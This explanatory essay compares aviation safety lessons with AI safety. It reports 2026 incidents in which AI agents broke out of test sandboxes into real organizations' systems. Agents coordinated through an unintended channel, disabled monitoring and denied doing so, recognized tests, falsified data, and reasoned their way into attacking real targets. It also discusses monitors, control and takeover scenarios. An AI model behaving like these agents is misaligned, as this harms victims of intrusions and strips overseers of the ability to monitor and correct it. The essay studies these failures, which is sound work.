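Landes called the costs of the searches enormous. He estimated a net cost of $194 million in 1974 dollars, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, without counting passengers' time. His calculation covered hijackings like those of the early 1970s and could not include the value of preventing a kind of attack that nobody had yet carried out.

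Dugan and colleagues later examined 828 hijacking attempts around the world before 1986. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced new attempts, and fewer hijackers headed for Cuba once it made hijacking a crime. When the researchers separated hijackers by motive, they found that the measures had significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. This suggests that the overall fall masked a much smaller effect on terrorists, though it does not prove that searches never stopped one.

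### Five faults and five routes

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the motive matters. Suppose a type of machine has five faults, and each causes 20 accidents a year. If engineers correct one, accidents fall from 100 to 80, because correcting it does not make the other four cause more accidents.

Suppose 100 attackers a year can choose among five routes that work equally well. If guards close one, the attackers who would have used it can take another, and there may still be 100 successful attacks. An investigator who studied only the closed route would see attacks there fall to zero and might think the fix had worked.

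This is too pessimistic about hijacking, because real routes are not equally good. Dugan and colleagues use a standard model of crime in which a person attacks only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of success, B is the benefit of success and C is the cost of failure, such as prison. If B and C are equal, the attacker needs a better than even chance. Suppose that the five routes offer chances of 90%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and that 100 people are considering an attack.

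| Routes closed | Best remaining chance | Successes if attackers fear failure | Successes if failure costs them nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| The best | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| The best two | 40% | 0 | 40 |

Closing two routes stops everyone who fears prison, even though three routes remain open. This is the best reply to the claim that attackers will always find another way in, because the defender only has to make the remaining routes unattractive. The parachute hijackings ended in roughly this way. After one success in 18 attempts and prison sentences averaging 43 years, nobody tried again in the period Landes studied.

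The last column is a warning about attackers who are willing to die. Better defenses make them fail more often but do not deter them. They may also value a single success so highly that they keep looking for a route the defenders have overlooked.

### Bombs, and a lesson out of date

Searching passengers did little to stop someone who put a bomb in a suitcase and stayed on the ground. In June 1985 a bomb in checked luggage destroyed Air India Flight 182, killing 329 people. Another destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270. These attacks show that the searches had left a deadlier method available, but they don't prove that the searches drove hijackers to use bombs, since people had bombed airliners before 1973.

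On September 11, 2001, 19 men hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. They relied partly on what airlines had learned from earlier hijackings. Crews had been taught to cooperate, avoid violence and get the plane on the ground, where negotiators could take over. This was good advice when hijackers wanted transport, money or publicity, because they needed to survive too, but it was disastrous against hijackers who wanted to use the aircraft as a weapon.

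Passengers on the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, heard by phone about the other attacks and fought back. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field without reaching its target. The passengers had abandoned the old advice, which had lasted for more than 30 years, little more than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center.

The attacks also exposed a weakness in how officials counted hijackings. The FAA considered a hijacking successful only if the hijackers reached their destination without immediate death or arrest, a definition that Dugan and colleagues point out would classify the September 11 hijackings as unsuccessful. Attackers who adapt can make both a safety measure and the statistics used to judge it obsolete.

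### The captain outside the door

Governments responded by requiring strong cockpit doors that pilots could lock against hijackers. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, described how such a door worked on an Airbus A320 flown by the German airline Germanwings. Entering the normal code on a keypad in the cabin only sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. An emergency code, provided in case the pilots had collapsed, opened the door after 15 seconds if nobody inside responded. But a pilot could override the emergency code with a switch that kept the door locked and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could extend that time by using the switch again.

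On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. According to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, the buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit sounded. A minute after that, someone started knocking on the door, and the knocking lasted three and a half minutes. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 144 passengers and six crew members (BEA, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*).

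The door had worked as its designers intended. They had allowed for a hijacker in the cabin and an unconscious pilot in the cockpit, but left the final decision to whoever was inside. The co-pilot had apparently tried out his plan on the previous flight. While the captain was away, he repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet, then changed it back. The plane was already descending on a controller's instructions, and French controllers' screens did not show the setting. The flight recorder stored it, but nobody had a reason to check it until after the crash.

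According to FlightGlobal, the BEA accepted that the door had contributed but did not recommend changing it, because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater risk. If the captain could always open the door from outside, a hijacker might force the captain to do so. Many airlines instead began requiring a second crew member to stay in the cockpit whenever a pilot left.

The BEA's 11 recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and support, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. The co-pilot's private doctors knew he was seriously ill but did not tell the aviation authorities. He hid his illness because he feared losing his license. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training. His insurance would have made a one-time payment of €58,799 if he had become permanently unfit to fly, and his medical history made it hard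 to buy more coverage.

Accident investigation was therefore useful even though the crash was deliberate. Pilots have less reason to hide an illness or a mistake if they can report it without losing their livelihood or license. But states may be less willing to share what they learn about deliberate acts. Saudi Arabia opened an investigation under international rules into a stabbing in a flydubai cockpit on September 30, 2026. According to Claims Journal, it was still unclear in mid-November whether the country would publish even a preliminary report.

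### Signals that give a false position

Attackers can now interfere with aircraft from a distance. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals that aircraft use to find their position. A spoofer sends false signals, so the receiver may calculate a position that looks normal but is wrong. IATA found that reports of jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, while reports of spoofing rose 193%.

These are counts of reports rather than rates per flight, so they do not measure exactly how much the danger grew. But such a large increase in two years illustrates that the past is a weaker guide to deliberate interference than to wear and tear. A war or a cheaper transmitter can change the number of attacks much faster than metal fatigue spreads through a fleet.

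Spoofing also weakens the usual safety assumption that equipment either works or shows signs of failure. A pilot who loses the satellite signal knows to use something else, but one who receives a convincing false position may not. IATA says backup systems keep flights safe, and these help most when they don't rely on the same signals. A second satellite receiver protects against a broken receiver, but the same false transmission might give both the wrong position.

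### Error and misuse in AI

AI failures can come from ordinary error, from people misusing a model, or from a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The three may look alike in a list of incidents, but a fix affects each one differently.

Ordinary error is the kind of AI failure most like a mechanical fault. An agent that mistakes a real government form for a practice copy is not trying to defeat the people who correct it. Developers can replay the failure, change the software or training, and tell other companies what they found. Publishing a report on the failure will not cause the next model to fail in a new way, although the model may do so for other reasons.

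A person misusing a model can respond to every fix, for example by rewording a forbidden request that failed. Average results on a fixed list of known attacks may therefore make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, includes tests in which automated attackers read the model's answers and adjust their approach. OpenAI scores these tests by the worst result, so if an attacker has 100 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

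In the same report's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

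As with hijacking, defenses can still work by making attacks harder. A company that hosts its model can watch for repeated attempts and close the account, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it had flagged as high risk. A casual attacker may give up after a few refusals. These measures are much less effective when people can download the weights, because an attacker can then make as many attempts as their computers allow without anyone noticing.

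### Models that recognize a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its cars recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because it has been trained on vast amounts of text and many artificial tasks.

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized safety tests and sometimes told the researchers so. More recent models do this too. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, with simulated responses from the software tools.

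| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Serious misbehavior flagged by a monitor | 73 tasks | 34 tasks |

GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than the older model but recognized tests more often, so it might have behaved better only because it recognized the tests. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that test recognition the model put into words does not explain the improvement, but it cannot rule out recognition that the model did not write down.

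Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found much higher rates in its own artificial scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a setting that allowed more reasoning. In one scenario, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, partly because the model recognized so many tests and partly because Apollo had only three days to test it.

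Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, and it often considered whether its surroundings were real. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before acting. A model that is willing to do harm in a simulation could do real harm if it made the same mistake.

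OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Its overview, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and performed about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects later versions to recognize every test unless OpenAI changes course. That is a lot to infer from a few models, but the recent trend is bad for anyone who relies on tests.

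A fix can fail this way even if nobody, including the model, intends to hide anything. Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test that training can improve a model's behavior mainly in situations resembling the test. Each round of correction could then make the remaining problem harder to see.

### Which methods fit which cause

| Cause of failure | What may happen after a fix | Most useful methods |
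|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The same error becomes rarer | Investigation, near-miss reports and shared fixes |
| Human misuse | People look for another route | Testing by adaptive attackers, several layers of defense, and care over what to publish |
| Different behavior in tests | The model passes the test but still fails in use | Realistic and unfamiliar tests, monitoring of real use, and limits on what the model can do |

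Aviation's methods for learning from accidents are best suited to ordinary error. They still help with misuse, because investigators need to know how an attacker got in, but developers also have to anticipate what the attacker will try next. If reports fall, the defense may be working, or attackers may have moved somewhere the developer is not looking.

Security methods are useful for models that recognize tests because these methods do not assume good behavior. Volkswagen's cars failed when researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads, and developers can likewise compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in real work. Looking for mistakes in real work is safe only if those mistakes would do limited harm.

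Deterrence is less certain to work against a model than against a hijacker. Nobody knows whether the prospect of being caught and shut down would restrain a model with harmful aims, and punishing it in training may only teach it to pass more tests. A developer can instead limit the damage by giving an agent only the access it needs and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. The Germanwings crash is a reason to keep that approval outside the agent's control, because the co-pilot who brought down the plane used the cockpit door's lock to keep the captain out.

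## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into other organizations' computer systems. The developers responded somewhat as airlines do after a near miss. They searched their records, published what they found, let outsiders investigate and changed how they test their models. These cases show how well aviation's method works on frontier AI while the damage is still small enough to learn from.

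Many of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a developer gives a model a target to attack inside a sandbox and switches off the filters that normally block hacking, to find out what the model can do before releasing it. The table compares three cases, using the companies' own reports and, for the Australian case, documents the government gave to parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's four incidents |
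|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agents | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date of break-in | July 11–13 | June 19 | January onward |
| Damage | Agents ran code on 41 production machines and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Agent read non-public data and program files, but apparently no patient records | Models entered several organizations' systems, reached several hundred rows of one company's data and spread malicious software to 15 systems |
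| Who noticed | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic, in later reviews |
| Delay before the developer told the victim | 7 days after the break-in ended | 83 days | More than six months in the slowest case |
| Outside investigators | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Australian agencies | METR |
| Stated cause | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents | A security flaw in the portal | An open internet connection, then also biased reasoning and recklessness |
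| Main fix | Shut down the model, restrict network access and add monitoring | Secure the portal | Seal the test environments and add monitoring |

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to May 8, when an agent in training received a task it could not complete without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online and failed, but it left a file in a software service that many agents shared. Within a week, other agents were using the service as a message board to ask one another for data. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed around the same time.

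On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked the shared service offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs on July 5 and 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

The next day, agents got online again through a different flaw in the same software. They went to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous agents whose owner the company could not identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after a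 new alarm, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

OpenAI's leaders had several chances to prevent this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the incident responders did not understand its significance when they made the July repairs. Similarly, after the valve failure at Davis-Besse, the people who knew about a danger had not told the people who needed to act on it.

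OpenAI blames the break-ins on a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This resembles Amalberti's description of accidents in ultra-safe systems. But OpenAI had warnings from alarms and an outage, much as the FAA had records of close passes near Reagan National. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

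For Hugging Face's own investigation, its staff wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attackers' commands because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Crash investigators do not face this obstacle. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, ran it on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

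### An email to a public inbox

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending at OpenAI's request, not taking a hacking test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics service run by another, Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The team waited another four weeks, then emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

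*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The incident might also have affected three other government systems. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported Albanese as saying that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information.

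The direct harm was therefore small. But the agent entered the portal three weeks before other agents attacked Hugging Face, and if OpenAI had been reading its logs promptly, it would have had one more reason to stop its tests.

OpenAI also said nothing publicly about one episode until outsiders found it. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

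Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. An Anthropic model had a milder failure when it sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department, but this happened during office work, as did the Medicare breach. Developers therefore cannot prevent all such incidents by securing their hacking tests.

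### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Anthropic started searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

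The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not looked.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had written that their surroundings were simulated, and the company largely accepted these statements as sincere. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real.

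On September 9 Anthropic revised this account and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning alone. Its researchers had since rerun the models from different points in each incident, changed some of the evidence and compared what the models did.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and then used it to get into a security company's systems. In reruns of the incident, clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given each piece of evidence on its own, were much more likely to identify the system as real. The model could apparently interpret the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its task.

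Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when reruns included clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

July's account described a model that stopped by itself. In most reruns that model kept attacking, so its good behavior may have been luck. Investigators could not have discovered this from the original incident alone.

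Anthropic now says its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The open connection let the models reach real systems but doesn't explain why they attacked them. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Its staff came across the records in August while collecting material for METR. They then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. So the outside inquiry helped before METR reported anything, because Anthropic had to gather evidence for it.

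METR has at least eight weeks for the investigation. It can see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These are better terms than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. Both inquiries still needed the developer's agreement, whereas an airline cannot refuse an investigation after a crash.

### Failures after the fixes

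Some failures recurred quickly. OpenAI's July repairs kept its agents off the internet for about two days. Many of the agents that got around the repairs had trained while the original message board was in use, and closing the software flaw did not change whatever the model had learned from it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control.

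OpenAI later took much stronger measures. It removed the vulnerable service from its test environment, stopped training the model that had caused most of the damage, and restricted access to that model's weights. OpenAI has not reported another breach like the one at Hugging Face. But in October it disclosed that agents working on its code had weakened an internal system that monitors for misbehavior, and that one agent had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were carrying out two coding tasks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reported that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and planned stricter safety requirements.

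In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a high rate. Before acting, the later models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Because models may behave differently when they recognize a test, nobody can be sure how often these two would attack a real system.

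The company also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Others that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. This is a good reason to base at least one safeguard on the agent's actions rather than its explanation of them.

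Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. OpenAI's Medicare breach makes this less reassuring, although that agent also lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public models.

### Europe has asked questions but opened no case

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules.

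By December 6 the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected formal cases in December or January. If the Commission found a violation, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

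The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the law applies to them. The Commission might reply that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption does cover such tests, the law will not reach some of the most dangerous work developers do before releasing a model.

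### Why the damage stayed small

All of these incidents met the condition of bounded damage. Hugging Face rebuilt its affected systems, Services Australia secured its portal, and the developers could still shut down their models. Nobody is known to have died or been seriously injured.

No physical limit comparable to an aircraft's size capped the damage the agents could do. The damage stayed small partly because they were pursuing narrow tasks. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 spread its package to 15 systems in about an hour, before the software library's security system removed it. A model with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done more damage.

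OpenAI's agents also gained control of systems the company needed for its own tests. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, then rebuild a group of compromised machines. They succeeded, but it is unclear what would happen if a more capable agent damaged the systems people would use to stop it.

### When the means of correction fails

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will have only one real chance to get artificial superintelligence (ASI) right, because a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody able to try again. He compares the problem to building space probes, which engineers cannot visit after launch.

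NASA's engineers had planned for this difficulty by designing the Viking 1 lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

Yudkowsky argues that a plan for correcting mistakes is no help if a mistake destroys it. AI developers rely on their ability to monitor a model, shut it down and change its weights. OpenAI's October incident was a small example of how they could lose this ability, because the agents weakened a monitoring system that people would have used to catch them. People still discovered this and could repair the system, which would not be possible after a failure like Viking 1's.

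His second example is about what engineers can learn beforehand. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidizer had probably leaked slowly into the pipes during the probe's 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the physics extremely well, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

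Yudkowsky argues that the lessons from weaker AI systems may not be enough, because people can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. A model that reasons well may be able to predict whether an attempt to take control could succeed, and behave accordingly. He compares testing weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a patient thief would repay the loan just as an honest person would.

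Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a project is survivable because many of its failures are small and survivable. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, partly from the lessons of the First World War. Its army could lose a battle in 1940 and fight another, but once Germany had conquered the country, France could not extend the forts. Yudkowsky applies the same argument to Barak's hope that well-behaved superintelligences could restrain a hostile one. Such a balance might work, but if it failed, people could not design a better one.

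### What smaller failures can teach

Yudkowsky's critics had answered earlier versions of this argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often confused the claim that people must succeed on the first attempt that could be fatal with the claim that they cannot learn about alignment from experiments before then. Christiano expected trial and error to teach developers a lot about which methods work.

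The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. People can learn from any failure short of an existential one, for example by catching an AI system that is trying to take over. He adds that people sometimes succeed at a difficult project the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing under similar conditions where mistakes do less harm. His main worry is that the conditions available for practicing with AI may not be similar enough.

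Carlsmith defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He then considers who might have it.

| Who could take over | How people might prevent this |
|---|---|
| One agent acting alone | Keep the rest of the world powerful enough to stop any single agent |
| Several agents working together | Stop them from coordinating, and rely less on AI to guard against AI |
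| Many agents seeking power separately within a short time | Very difficult, because cutting off communication would not be enough |
| Many agents seeking power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

If no single agent ever gains this ability, people never face the first kind of fatal attempt. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible and worth working toward. Groups of agents are harder to guard against, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, and the systems doing the restraining might join the attack.

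The Hugging Face breach makes his concern about coordination more pressing. Nobody at OpenAI had designed a way for the agents to talk to one another, but the agents made one from a shared software service. When OpenAI closed it, they found another and developed rules for directing messages, sharing files and settling conflicts. The agents were only trying to solve test problems, but developers now know that separate agents can organize themselves through a channel nobody intended.

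Slow detection also weakens the protection Carlsmith sees in having more time. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident. Several agents could have failed during those months before anyone corrected the first failure.

### How much carries over to stronger systems

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith agree that developers can learn from weaker AI. They disagree about how much of that learning will still hold for a system that could defeat its developers. This disagreement matters because even very useful experience may not reduce the danger enough.

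Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first system capable of an irretrievable failure would have a 50% chance of causing one if developers had learned nothing from earlier models. Even if their experience removed 90% of that risk, a 5% chance would remain. Over five such systems, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one irretrievable failure would be about 23%. If experience removed 99.9% of the risk, the chance over five systems would be about 0.25%.

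The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Anthropic had seen milder versions of its models' faults before the break-ins came to light. One model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' passwords without permission. LeCun and Christiano would hope for this order, with milder faults seen before serious ones. The lower rates of harmful behavior in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggest that some corrections carry over between models.

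But those early signs did not prepare Anthropic for what Mythos 5 did. The company's safety tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution inside the permitted area and gave mixed evidence about whether the surroundings were real. As with Mars Observer, the developers had relevant experience but had not reproduced the conditions that mattered. They could recover because the failure was small, whereas Yudkowsky worries about developers making the same kind of mistake with a system where recovery would be impossible.

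Developers could measure how well their lessons carry over by predicting, before testing each new model, how often it will fail in unfamiliar situations. If the predictions stayed accurate as models became much more capable, that would support Christiano's and Carlsmith's position, while frequent surprises like Mythos 5 would support Yudkowsky's. Even a long run of accurate predictions would leave some doubt, because all the models tested would have been too weak to take control, and one strong enough to do so might behave differently.
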